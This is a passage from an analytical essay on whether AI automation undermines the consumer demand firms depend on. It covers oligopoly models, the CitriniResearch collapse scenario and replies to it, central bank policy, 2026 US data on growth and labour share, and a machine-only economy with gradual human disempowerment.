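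Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects to this treatment in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. He argues that people with money to spend would create demand for things made by humans, even at higher prices, and that the model can't represent this because it treats the payment as a constant. He also points to Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment and slightly increased part-time work.

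The Alaskan result is good evidence that a modest payment doesn't make people stop working, but not much evidence about whether firms would automate less. If Santens is right that a basic income would help people find new paid work, though, it would raise *η*, the share of lost wages that they recover, which narrows the gap in the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their result does not cover every kind of basic income.

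A tax on profits fails for a simpler reason. In the example, a firm gains 4.5 cents per task by choosing 65% over 35%. A 50% tax cuts that to 2.25 cents, which is still a gain. (This assumes the government spends the revenue in ways that don't depend on how much each firm automates.)

Profit-sharing has a small effect on how much firms automate. Workers spend some of their share on the product, so firms get back some of the lost sales, but even if the law gave workers all the profit, the seven firms would still automate 61% of tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily to gain customers, because workers would spend 50 cents of each dollar on the product and the firm would get a seventh of that, about 7 cents. Henry Ford likewise got back little of what he paid his workers through their purchases of his cars.

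An agreement between firms would work if all seven joined and kept to it. Each would then gain 6.1 cents per task. But if only six agree on a common rate of automation, they choose 40% and gain 4.8 cents each, while the seventh automates 65% and gains 9.1 cents. Each firm would therefore rather stay out while the others agree. In some industries, rivals can enforce an agreement by punishing any firm that breaks it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this would work here, because firms can't easily see how much work a competitor has automated, and punishing it afterwards won't undo an investment already made.

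A tax on each automated task makes a firm pay for the sales it takes from the others. In the example those lost sales come to 30 cents, so a firm saves 70 cents, pays 30 in tax and loses 5 in its own sales, and it stops automating at 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they cause to others. Unlike the firms, a tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records, although automation would still be hard to measure. A country that was alone in taxing automation might also drive it abroad.

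Whether owners should welcome the tax depends on who gets the revenue, which is 10.5 cents for every task in the industry. If the government spent the revenue elsewhere, firms would end up 4.4 cents below their profits without automation, which is worse than the untaxed race. If it returned all of it to firms in fixed sums that didn't depend on how much each firm automated, they would gain the full 6.1 cents. The government could also return a seventh to firms and pay the rest to the industry's workers, employed or not. If the workers spent half of what they received on the product, owners would gain the same 1.6 cents as in the untaxed race, and workers' income would be 84.5% of its old level instead of 54.5%. Returning slightly more to firms would leave both owners and workers better off than in the untaxed race. In Saint-Paul's model, a tax to fund a basic income could not make owners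 as a class better off.

### Where the lost spending might go

The model assumes that when a firm lays off a worker, some of the lost wages never return to the industry. But the 70 cents the firm saves still belongs to someone, and it could return in several ways.

An extension of the model lets owners spend some of their profits on the product, but this narrows the gap only slightly. If owners spent 30% of their profits this way, the seven firms would automate 63% of tasks instead of 65%. If they spent half, as workers do with their incomes, the rate would be 61%. In the prisoner's dilemma above, owners would have to spend about 117% of the savings from each automated task to make up for the lost wages.

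Owners could also spend their extra money on something else. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich people already have enough everyday goods, so their extra money goes to luxuries or savings. A maker of cheap shoes can't quickly start building yachts, because it has the wrong factory, brand and staff. This is a good answer for the shoe company but a weaker one for owners in general, because yacht builders have owners too. The result that workers and owners both lose applies to one industry. Across the whole economy, yacht builders may gain some of what shoe companies lose.

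Some of the money firms pay for AI goes to people who build data centres and power plants, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also count these new jobs as part of *η*. If displaced workers moved into jobs that paid more than their old ones, *η* would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little. They think this is unlikely because workers displaced in the past had large, lasting losses of earnings.

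Falling wages could also stop the race to automate, since people would become cheaper to employ. But with AI at 30 cents a task, the wage would have to fall by about two thirds, from $1 to about 32 cents, before all seven firms preferred to keep their workers.

Prices fall in this model, but that doesn't slow the layoffs, because a firm saves the same 70 cents per task whatever its product sells for. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a different forecast of collapse, instead describes falling prices as the natural brake on such a spiral. The lower prices in this model do make the loss to customers smaller than the loss of income suggests. With outside spending of 10, the price is about 6% lower at the 65% rate than at the 35% rate, which offsets a small part of the 28% fall in workers' income.

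The most serious objection concerns interest rates. As in the small economy described earlier, shifting income from workers to owners increases saving. If interest rates fall in response, other people and firms borrow and spend more, until they have used up the extra savings and total spending has recovered. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that in an economy where this adjustment works smoothly, the usual theory gives no reason to tax automation.

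They argue that it may not work smoothly because interest rates may already be near zero, leaving central banks little room to cut them, or because displaced workers may be unable to borrow against their future earnings, so lower rates don't help them. The first problem would reduce spending across the economy, but MacDonell, an economist whom Finviz quotes in reply to the same forecast of collapse, thinks the United States is far from that point. The second problem is common, but it doesn't clearly show that owners lose. Workers who can't borrow will cut their spending sharply, but cheaper credit can still lead others to spend instead. The workers and the firms that sold to them then suffer, while owners as a group may do well.

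The model can't settle this, because it covers one period and has no investment or interest rate. A version for the whole economy is in progress. For now, the paper claims to have found a weakness in how markets work, not a crisis already in progress. The sign to look for would be profits falling during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors, such as customer support, whereas standard theories of competition predict that cheaper technology raises profits.

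### How much the need for customers protects workers

Even if the lost spending never returns, being customers gives workers little bargaining power over their employer. An employee might warn that she will stop buying the firm's product if she loses her job, but by laying her off the firm would lose 5 cents in sales and save 70 cents in costs. Its six rivals would lose another 30 cents between them, but they don't decide whether she is laid off, and they have no reason to pay the firm to keep her.

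Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognises in this model Marx's idea that competition coerces firms into doing things that make sense for each of them but undermine the conditions capitalism needs. "Coerces" is a bit strong for the seven firms in the example, because one that stayed at 35% while the others went to 65% would survive, earning about 5% less than if it had joined them. A firm in an industry with thinner margins might not survive.

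If owners did act together, their need for customers would protect workers better, but only while AI remained hard to install. Suppose integration became easier, so that *k* fell from 1 to 0.3, and nothing else changed. The best automation rate for the seven firms together would then be 100%. Each would gain 20 cents per task, while workers' income would fall to 30% of its old level. The firms' revenue would fall too, but their savings would be larger than the loss, so even a perfectly enforced agreement between owners would not save any jobs.

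At that point a tax on automation has no excess left to correct, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income paid for by a tax on profits. They expect firms to gain from it too, because households would buy more. Profits before tax would rise, but owners as a class would get back only part of the tax, as in Saint-Paul's model. Here they would get back 50 cents per dollar if households spend half the money on the product, so a government would have to make them pay.

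## The forecast of a spending collapse and the American economy of 2026

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show how competing firms in one industry can lay off their own customers. In February 2026 the investment research firm CitriniResearch published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a story in which something similar happens to the whole United States. It takes the form of a memo written in June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their October 2026 peak. James van Geelen's firm wrote it with Alap Shah, who supplied the idea, and they call it a scenario, not a prediction. It still alarmed investors. Bloomberg, in *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), suggested that the market's dip that week may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

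### Layoffs that pay for more layoffs

In the story, AI improves and companies need fewer office workers. The people they lay off spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose sales. Those companies then cut staff and buy more AI to protect their profits, and the cycle repeats.

One example is ServiceNow, a real company that sells office software and charges clients for each employee who uses it. When its clients cut 15% of their staff, they also cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on the technology that is hurting it.

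In an ordinary recession, companies with falling sales stop investing, interest rates come down, and eventually building picks up again. CitriniResearch argues that this recovery wouldn't happen here because companies would pay for AI out of their wage budgets. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI bill quadruples while its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. Chip-makers therefore do well while the companies around them shrink, and the loop has "no natural brake".

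In the forecast, the damage spreads because the people losing their jobs were well paid. A product manager earning $180,000 becomes an Uber driver earning $45,000, and thousands of others do the same, which lowers pay for existing drivers. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their home mortgages, which lenders granted assuming borrowers would keep earning. The government, which gets most of its revenue from taxes on work, collects 12% less than its forecasters projected. The central bank can cut interest rates, but that doesn't restore the product manager's job, which an AI agent does for $200 a month.

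In the story, labour's share of GDP falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% by 2028. Commentators call the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

### Where the saved wages go

Economists quickly objected. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm Citadel Securities blamed the alarm on ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. The economist Brian Albrecht explains what those fundamentals are in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*.

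Albrecht's first argument comes from national accounting, where every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. The company in the example above cut its wage bill by $30 million and spent $15 million more on AI. Half of the lost wages went to the AI supplier, and the other half became profit for the company's owners or lower prices for its customers. Albrecht complains that Citrini never asks where the money went, although part of the answer is in its own figures. In its scenario, the largest technology companies are still spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, all of which is income for builders, chip-makers and power companies.

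This argument refutes both Ghost GDP and the claim in the 2028 part of the memo that "the output is still there" after households have stopped buying it. If the output is still there, somebody must be buying it, if only to add it to their inventories.

But the accounting rule that output equals income doesn't rule out a slump, because it holds in a depression too. In the small economy described earlier, output and income fell together when investment didn't rise. Albrecht says that owners' savings finance investment, but the rule doesn't guarantee that owners will want to invest enough to keep everyone employed.

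Albrecht's second argument is that the forecast leaves out price changes, which would slow the collapse. If AI makes routine office work cheap, the companies that buy this work save money, and they or their customers spend it on more of the same work or on something else. The revenue ServiceNow loses is money its clients save. Wages can adjust as well. He also relies on comparative advantage: if an AI is 100 times better than people at coding but only 10 times better at caring for patients, it should be used for coding while people provide the care. He accepts that their wages may fall.

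So the loop has a brake, but it may be slow. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff. Mortgage payments are also fixed in dollars, so a family whose pay falls along with prices struggles more to repay its debt. Albrecht accepts that panics and downward spirals happen, and says only that anyone predicting one needs a specific reason why the usual brakes would fail.

Albrecht's argument is stronger on the size and speed of the imagined collapse. The United States has about 160 million workers, so unemployment of 10% means more than 16 million people out of work. Even if office workers are half of all employees, as Citrini writes, the other half includes nurses and builders, and a hospital can't replace its nurses at a mid-year budget review. Albrecht doesn't dispute that some of the software companies in the story may well fail, but their failure wouldn't be enough to cause unemployment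 on that scale.

Albrecht calls a fall in labour's share from 56% to 46% a massive shift to the owners of capital. If the owners spend and invest that money, the economy can avoid a collapse without the laid-off workers' custom. To the extent that his argument holds, people have less leverage as customers.

### A central bank can decide between a slump and a boom

Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* points out that Citrini uses no explicit model of the economy, so nobody can check exactly why the crash happens. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) provides a model in which a similar crash is possible and works out what would prevent it.

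The model economy has workers and capitalists, who correspond to the owners in this discussion. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners earn only from capital, and they enjoy having wealth as well as spending it, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Firms can use machines for some tasks but need people for the rest. As AI improves, machines can do more tasks, so the owners' share of income rises.

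Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, where it was. Workers spend all their wages, so that money returns to firms as sales. The rest of output is the owners' income, and firms can sell it only if owners buy it to consume or invest. At a fixed interest rate, owners buy exactly as much as they earn at only one level of income.

In the paper's numerical example, owners start with 40% of income, or 400 out of a total output of 1,000. Automation then raises their share to 43%. If output stayed at 1,000, owners would receive 430 but wouldn't spend all of the extra 30, so some goods would go unsold and firms would cut production. Output stops falling at about 930, where the owners' 43% is again 400.

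If the central bank instead keeps everyone in work, output eventually rises to 1,100, because Fornaro and Wolf assume this much automation would raise the economy's capacity by 10%. They call their numbers highly speculative.

| | Before | Slump: interest rate held fixed | Boom: full employment, after some years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 930 | 1,100 |
| Workers' income | 600 | 530 | 627 |
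| Owners' income | 400 | 400 | 473 |

In the slump, workers lose 12% of their starting income and owners lose none of theirs. Owners do miss out on the extra 73 that a boom would bring, so they would like somebody to support spending. The central bank can do this by changing interest rates, without any owner having to pay workers to be customers.

Workers' consumption falls early in the boom and recovers later, because their share of income drops at once while productivity rises gradually as firms build new machines. Firms invest so heavily during this phase that the interest rate needed for full employment rises. Once the machines are built, workers' spending is still weak, and the central bank has to cut the rate below its original level to persuade owners to save less.

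Inflation makes the early years difficult. Firms that have automated want fewer workers, and will employ everyone only if wages fall relative to the prices of what firms sell. Since employers rarely cut wages in dollars, real wages fall through higher prices. Higher productivity pushes prices down, so the problem is worst when machines replace many workers but are only slightly more productive. A central bank that refuses to let inflation rise has to keep interest rates high and accept unemployment. It could face the rare combination of fast productivity growth, high inflation and a weak job market.

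The later danger is that the central bank can't cut interest rates far enough, because people can hold cash if rates fall much below zero. In a version of the example in which bonds initially pay 0.5% after inflation, the rate needed for full employment eventually falls below zero. The central bank can't cut rates that far, so output stays below capacity and firms invest less, which lowers future capacity.

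Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) describe another limit in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*. Their model, built at the Bank of Canada, also produces unemployment unless the central bank supports spending. But a central bank sets one policy for everybody and can't aim it at the industries where AI is replacing people. Rates low enough to help unemployed accountants might be too low for builders, who are already busy.

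Fornaro and Wolf don't say a slump is likely. They disagree with Citrini about whether low interest rates would help, because the two make different assumptions about whether laid-off people could find other work. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, some tasks always need a person, so enough spending creates enough jobs. Citrini assumes that AI keeps improving at the jobs people would move into. If that is right, a central bank might still restore total spending, but it couldn't restore employment.

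### Paying part of the wage bill

Fornaro and Wolf recommend that governments subsidise employment or cut labour taxes, which has the same effect in the model. The government pays a fixed percentage of every firm's wage bill and funds this by taxing each owner an amount that doesn't depend on what the owner does.

The subsidy deals with both of the central bank's problems. It makes labour cheaper for firms, so they have less reason to raise prices. It also moves income to people who spend all of it. In the example, automation has cut workers' share of income from 60% to 57%. A subsidy of 5% of the wage bill would bring it back to 60%, because 57 divided by 0.95 is 60. The tax on owners would be 3% of total output.

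Automation continues under the subsidy because Fornaro and Wolf assume it is too small to make a firm prefer people for any task a machine can do. The tax on automated tasks that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend, by contrast, works by stopping firms from automating some of those tasks. In a slump, a subsidy makes workers spend more, and the extra sales encourage firms to invest more. If everyone already has a job, the central bank responds to the extra spending by raising interest rates to prevent inflation, and firms invest less.

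A wage subsidy protects people less as their work loses value, because it shrinks along with their wages, like the transfer in Saint-Paul's model. A 5% subsidy adds $3,000 to a salary of $60,000 but gives nothing to someone without a salary. It also relies on a government willing and able to tax owners. Cutting payroll taxes would be easier politically, but these taxes bring in over a third of US federal revenue, and the government would have to replace the lost money.

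### Growth of 4.3%, and who produced it

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and stronger business investment, driven by software and the construction of AI facilities.

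About a third of the upward revision to growth came from lower estimates of prices. BEA raised its growth estimate by 0.9 points after adjusting for inflation, but by only 0.6 points before adjusting. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) attributes the higher figure for software investment mainly to new data on software prices.

Consumer spending and private fixed investment (buildings, equipment and software) together grew at a rate of 5.8%. Consumer spending grew by 4.2% and fixed investment by 12%, according to Niu (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%*, a Chinese news report on the same release. These rates imply that investment was about a fifth of the total and supplied about two fifths of its growth. Consumers supplied the other three fifths, so AI investment was adding a great deal to demand without replacing consumer spending.

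Some of this spending went abroad, since many of the chips and servers are imported. The economist James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that imports reduced the net contribution of AI investment. Niu reports that trade as a whole took 3.2 points off growth.

Investment was also very uneven. Spending on AI equipment rose by 37.4% while housing investment fell by 3.3% in the first estimate (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market*). The economist Baker thinks AI is pulling resources away from everything else (2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Companies in parts of the country couldn't find construction workers, and investment in buildings other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025.

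None of this refutes the Citrini story, in which 2026 brings record profits and mid-to-high single-digit GDP growth before adjusting for inflation, and the recession arrives only in 2027. Actual GDP grew at 6.2% in the third quarter by the same measure, and profits rose by $206 billion after rising by $384 billion in the second. Citrini and Albrecht could both have expected numbers like these.

Interest rates are a better test. In the scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds starts falling in late 2026, from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months, as investors see that consumers will spend less. By the end of October, the actual ten-year rate had risen by about one percentage point over the year. Baker reports a general view that AI spending caused most of the rise, which would mean that companies were competing to borrow savings rather than leaving them idle. He isn't sure he agrees, and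 suggests that investors may expect the central bank to keep its own rate higher.

The year looks a little like the first phase of Fornaro and Wolf's boom, with heavy investment, rising interest rates and inflation of 3.8% in the twelve months to October. A war with Iran and soaring chip prices could also explain some of the inflation. But the weak job market is missing. Layoffs were at historically low levels, according to Niu, though hiring was only moderate. Interest rates were also far from zero, since Brown was writing about whether the central bank might raise them.

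### Less than half of national income

In the third quarter, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from production, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year was on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates a different labour share, which covers businesses outside farming. It includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work, which BEA's figure for employees' pay leaves out. BLS reported that this share was 52.8% in the second quarter (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares this with 53.7% one quarter earlier and 63.9% in early 2000.

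The 49.6% figure doesn't show that the economy has nearly reached the 46% that Citrini forecasts. Citrini gives no source for its starting figure of 56%, but it is closer to the BLS series. If it comes from that series, labour's share has already fallen about a third of the way from 56% to 46%, and growth has sped up. A fall in labour's share evidently doesn't have to cause a slump, at least over a couple of years and during an investment boom.

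A drop in the share also doesn't prove that wages are falling. Suppose total income grows by 6.2% in a year while workers' share drops from 50.4% to 49.6%. Total pay still rises by 4.5%. If prices rise by 3.8%, workers as a group gain about 0.7%, and the average worker gains less if more people have jobs. The share also counts a cleaner's wages and a chief executive's bonus together as pay.

It is hard to say how much of the decline is due to AI. The BLS share was falling long before companies had AI that could do office work. When companies buy computers rapidly, that can also lower the 49.6% figure without making anyone richer. Gross domestic income includes the money that covers wear and tear on equipment, and a server wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than a factory building. When companies own more servers, a larger part of gross income goes to replacing them.

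The larger problem with using 2026 as evidence is that most people still work. Half of the country's very large income still goes to employees, who spend most of it. Data centres need builders and electricians, some of whom were in short supply. The economy has grown quickly while workers' share of income has shrunk, but owners are still far from having to manage without workers.

### Savings, shares and the top tenth

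Household saving fell for most of the year, though it should rise if income moves from people who spend it to people who save it. Americans saved 5.1% of their after-tax income in September 2025, according to Mark (2026), in *Americans are saving just 3.8% of their income*. By September 2026 the rate was 3.6%. It rose to 4.1% in October, when income after tax and inflation grew by 0.5% and consumer spending was flat, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis reports in *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). One month's rise is too little to show that consumers have begun to cut back. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites a forecast that overall growth would slow to 2.9% in the fourth quarter, which is still healthy.

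The household saving rate is a poor test of Fornaro and Wolf's argument because it misses much of what owners save. When a company keeps its profits and builds a data centre with them, its shareholders have in effect saved, but the money never appears in their household income. A rise in share prices doesn't count as income either, but anything people spend because of it does count as spending. If a family with an after-tax income of $200,000 spends $210,000 in a year when its shares rise by $100,000, its saving rate by the official measure is minus 5%, even though it is $90,000 richer.

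Many families may have been in that position. Baker attributes the strong growth in consumer spending to stock market gains, and says most people aren't seeing the economy's growth themselves. Niu describes high-income households as the main force behind consumption. If so, consumer spending can grow for a while without broad wage gains, but a fall in share prices could end that growth even without layoffs.

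The share of spending that comes from the rich is uncertain. CitriniResearch writes that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending and the top 20% for about 65%, again without giving a source. The monthly official figures don't divide spending by income, so such estimates have to combine them with other data on households. If both percentages are right, someone in the top tenth spends on average at least three times as much as someone in the next tenth, and at least nine times as much as the average for everybody below the top tenth.

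The answer also depends on what counts as spending. The national accounts include medical care that insurers and government programmes pay for. Poorer and older people receive a lot of this care, so counting it makes consumption look more equal than counting only what people pay for themselves.

Citrini's forecast depends on the rich mattering this much because its recession starts with well-paid office workers. Citrini estimates that if 2% of white-collar jobs disappeared, discretionary spending (what people buy beyond necessities) would fall by 3% to 4%, and it says white-collar workers account for about 75% of such spending. If 2% of them, with average spending habits, stopped buying anything but necessities, the fall would be 1.5%. For it to reach 3% or 4%, the people laid off would need to have spent at least twice as much as the average white-collar worker, or those who still had jobs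 would have to cut back out of fear, and Citrini's story includes both.

The top tenth of earners also includes owners, not just office workers who might lose their jobs. Owners' income would rise if AI replaced employees, so the more of the top tenth's spending comes from owners, the less a wave of layoffs would reduce it, and the safer owners would be from the collapse that Citrini describes. But even on Citrini's estimate, the other nine tenths of earners do nearly half of the buying, and a supermarket chain or a phone company would find it very hard to do without them.

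## An economy that produces and sells without human customers

If machines did all the work, people could buy things only if somebody gave them money. cousin_it, whose November 2026 post called the "who will buy?" question a fallacy, thinks owners would have no business reason to give people money, because their companies could buy from one another.

### What a customer gives in return

As cousin_it writes, anyone with a pile of food can feed it to lions, and the lions will supply plenty of demand. But lions give almost nothing back, so nobody runs a business this way. Companies sell things to get other things. People with wages are useful customers because, as a group, they provide work in exchange for what they buy. People whose money comes from the owners are more like the lions, because when they spend it, the owners get their own money back and have fewer goods.

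An AI company could be a better customer. It uses up electricity as a person uses up food, and other companies can hire it, possibly for fewer resources than a person would need to do the same job. *When AIs become consumers* lists energy, memory, network access and processing power as things AI buyers would want. cousin_it suggests that the purpose of such an economy would be growth. A company with some land makes goods, sells them to other companies and uses the proceeds to take over more land.

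In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program. An automated investment fund then buys the company, which switches from making batteries for family cars to making them for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. In Alexander's simplest case, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could sell to each other and expand indefinitely, whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. He said he did not know whether a whole economy could consist only of companies selling to each other in this way.

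The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), gives a reason to expect such a loop to grow quickly. Economics students learn that extra workers don't use up a fixed supply of jobs, because there is always more worth doing. They also learn that most products get cheaper as factories make more of them. An AI that could do whatever an ambitious adult can do would be both a worker and a product. As companies made more of it, it would get cheaper and there would still be work for it to do, so they would make even more. Byrnes compares such an AI to cyanobacteria, which build copies of themselves from common materials and sunlight and can double in a day.

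### One hundred machines

Suppose a group of owners has 100 machines that need no human labour. In a year the machines produce 20 units of goods, after replacing whatever has worn out. A unit is either one new machine or consumer goods that cost the same to make. The owners buy and consume 5 units, and their companies buy the other 15 as new machines. Every unit is sold, and the next year starts with 115 machines.

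Those produce 23 units, and if the owners again take a quarter, the stock grows by another 15%. In general:

growth rate = output per machine − consumption per machine

| Consumed each year, per 100 machines | Growth per year | Machines after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 3,834 |
| 5 by owners | 15% | 1,637 |
| 5 by owners, 5 by the public | 10% | 673 |
| 20 by anyone | 0% | 100 |

In all four rows, the companies sell everything they produce. In the third row, the owners pay for a basic income and the public spends it. After 20 years the owners consume 34 units a year, when they could have been consuming 82. No machine is idle here, as some would be in a slump, so customers who pay with the owners' money are only an expense to the owners.

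The example assumes that machines make everything they need, including their own parts and power. No industry has reached that point. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, says that only about half the value of American computers and electronics goes to capital across the whole supply chain, and the rest pays people. Capital's share has been very stable.

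Growth at 15% also can't last long, because in a century it would multiply the stock more than a million times. Byrnes expects few lasting shortages, because designers can work around rare materials and there is plenty of open land for solar panels. That may be right for the first few doublings, but eventually the machines would need land and energy that people were using.

### Losing influence as workers and as customers

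Kulveit and colleagues point out that people now guide the economy, mostly without trying to, through the jobs they take and the things they buy. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP. If machines did the work and bought most of the output, people would lose influence as workers and as consumers, and strikes and boycotts would lose most of their force.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for their milder outcome, in which people stay well off but lose influence. Suppose the public owns 10 of the 100 machines and consumes everything they produce, which is 2 units a year. The other 90 belong to owners who increase their stock of machines by 15% a year. After 20 years the public is as well off as before, but it owns less than 1% of the machines, and few companies would design products for it.

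In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. They are outbid for land and energy, and companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Food and housing would be expensive, but thinking would cost little, so some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could still be very cheap.

### Trade without a living wage

Comparative advantage does not prevent this. Suppose a robot can write 100 programs a day or sort 1,000 boxes of parts, while a person can write a tenth of a program or sort 10 boxes. The robot is a thousand times better at programming but only a hundred times better at sorting, so the person should sort. Some trade of this kind is nearly always possible. But no employer will pay more for the person's 10 boxes than it would cost to have the robot sort them, which takes a hundredth of its day:

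highest daily pay = (person's output / robot's output) × value of the robot's day

Suppose also that the robot and the person each need 20 kilowatt-hours of energy a day. The person's share covers growing food and heating a home. Energy normally costs 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, and there are no other costs. What the person can earn, and what it will buy, depends on what is scarce:

| | Robots scarce | Robots and energy plentiful | Only energy scarce |
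|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a robot's day | $1,000 | $5 | $1,000 |
| Energy, per kilowatt-hour | $0.25 | $0.25 | $50 |
| Person's highest daily pay | $10 | $0.05 | $10 |
| Person's daily cost of living | $5 | $5 | $1,000 |

In the first column, chips are hard to make, so there are few robots, and a day's programming is worth $1,000. Taking a robot off programming to sort 10 boxes would cost its owner $10, so the person can earn up to $10 for sorting them, which is enough to live on.

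Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026), argues that humans could keep doing work that AI does better. In his example, an hour's appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor only $200. But the same computing power would earn $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient. Smith argues that computing power will stay scarce in this sense no matter how much there is, because a richer economy will find more valuable uses for it.

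In the second column, companies can build as many robots as they like, and competition drives the value of a robot's day down to the $5 of energy it uses. The person can earn 5 cents. Cheaper energy wouldn't help, because the robot would get cheaper too. With unlimited machines, people can live on their pay only if they can do some task with as little energy as a machine. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Tabarrok rejects the idea that running AI will cost nothing. A commenter replies that AI only has to be easy to scale up and cheaper than keeping a person alive.

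In the third column, only a shortage of energy limits the number of robots. Since 20 kilowatt-hours produce $1,000 worth of programs, companies will bid up to $50 per kilowatt-hour. The person still earns $10, but a day's food and heating now cost $1,000. cousin_it describes a similar case, comparing people to the small animals in the video game *Factorio*. If the animals offered a factory owner twigs in exchange for their water, the owner would refuse, because the factory could turn the water into something worth more than twigs.

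Smith concedes this point. He notes that horses were good at pulling things, but stables took up city land and looking after the animals took people's time. When cars arrived, the land and the time had better uses. Smith now presents his essay as an argument for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use. He also thinks chips may remain the bottleneck, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. If he is right, the first column could last a long time, but that would depend on chips staying hard to make. *On comparative advantage and AGI* is right that no economic law guarantees decent pay or a job for everyone who wants one.

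Matthew Barnett, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), makes the argument for a whole economy with a standard formula:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

*L* is labour, including AI workers, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, so it is proportional to A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c. With exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, if AI multiplied labour by 100 while capital only doubled, the wage would fall by 80%. If capital also grew a hundredfold, the wage would fall by 37%, because land would still be fixed. A 58% improvement in technology would offset that 37% fall.

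Barnett therefore thinks it plausible that wages will rise for many years after AI can do every job. In the long run he expects them to fall, because technology has physical limits and the supply of land is fixed. He puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He makes clear that these are guesses, and they cover only wages. A family whose solar panels produced 20 kilowatt-hours a day would make $1,000 a day in the third column without working.

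### Somebody has to want the output

Alexander raised an objection to his own story, that it would be strange for people to build an economy that served nobody's wants. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every chain of sales should end with something a person wants. A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop of steel and robots, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would.

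One reason to keep producing without human customers is to own more. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share on himself, but prefers to let the company build more data centres. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that only people consume things for their own sake. Byrnes replied that plenty of people spend money on ambitious projects, as Jeff Bezos does with about $2 billion a year for his rocket company, and that the economy wouldn't collapse if everyone did. AIs could also pursue projects, whether or not their programmers chose those projects. The commenter answered that if every listed company suddenly put all its money into rockets, investors and banks would take huge losses. Those losses would come from the suddenness of the change, so an economy whose owners had always wanted rockets would avoid them.

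So the objection shows that somebody has to want the output, but a few people with very large ambitions would be enough.

Their wants might have limits, though. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, worked out what it would take for automation to shrink the economy. In Patel's interview he names two conditions. Owners would have to reach a point where they wanted to buy nothing more, and they would also have to leave the money they didn't spend uninvested. He finds this combination very unlikely. Patel adds that it would be crazy to have such capable AI and not want more data centres to run it on. (Saint-Paul's model treats owners' purchases as too scattered to support mass production, but owners who buy machines all want much the same thing.)

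Even if both conditions held, the public might not gain any leverage. Suppose the owners of the 100 machines consume their 5 units and want only 10 new machines, which leaves 5 units' worth of capacity idle. These owners already have everything they want, so the idle capacity is no loss to them, and they have no reason to pay anyone to use it. They might give the goods away because they would lose so little by it, but they would be acting out of generosity rather than need.

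Owners with limited wants may also lose ground to others. Trammell points out that people who always want more capital will save more and so end up with most of the wealth. If two owners start with the same number of machines, and one consumes 10 units a year per 100 machines while the other consumes nothing, the second has 85% of their combined machines after 20 years. Imas replies that if capital became so plentiful that it earned little, investors would have less reason to save and would consume more.

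### Work that people want other people to do

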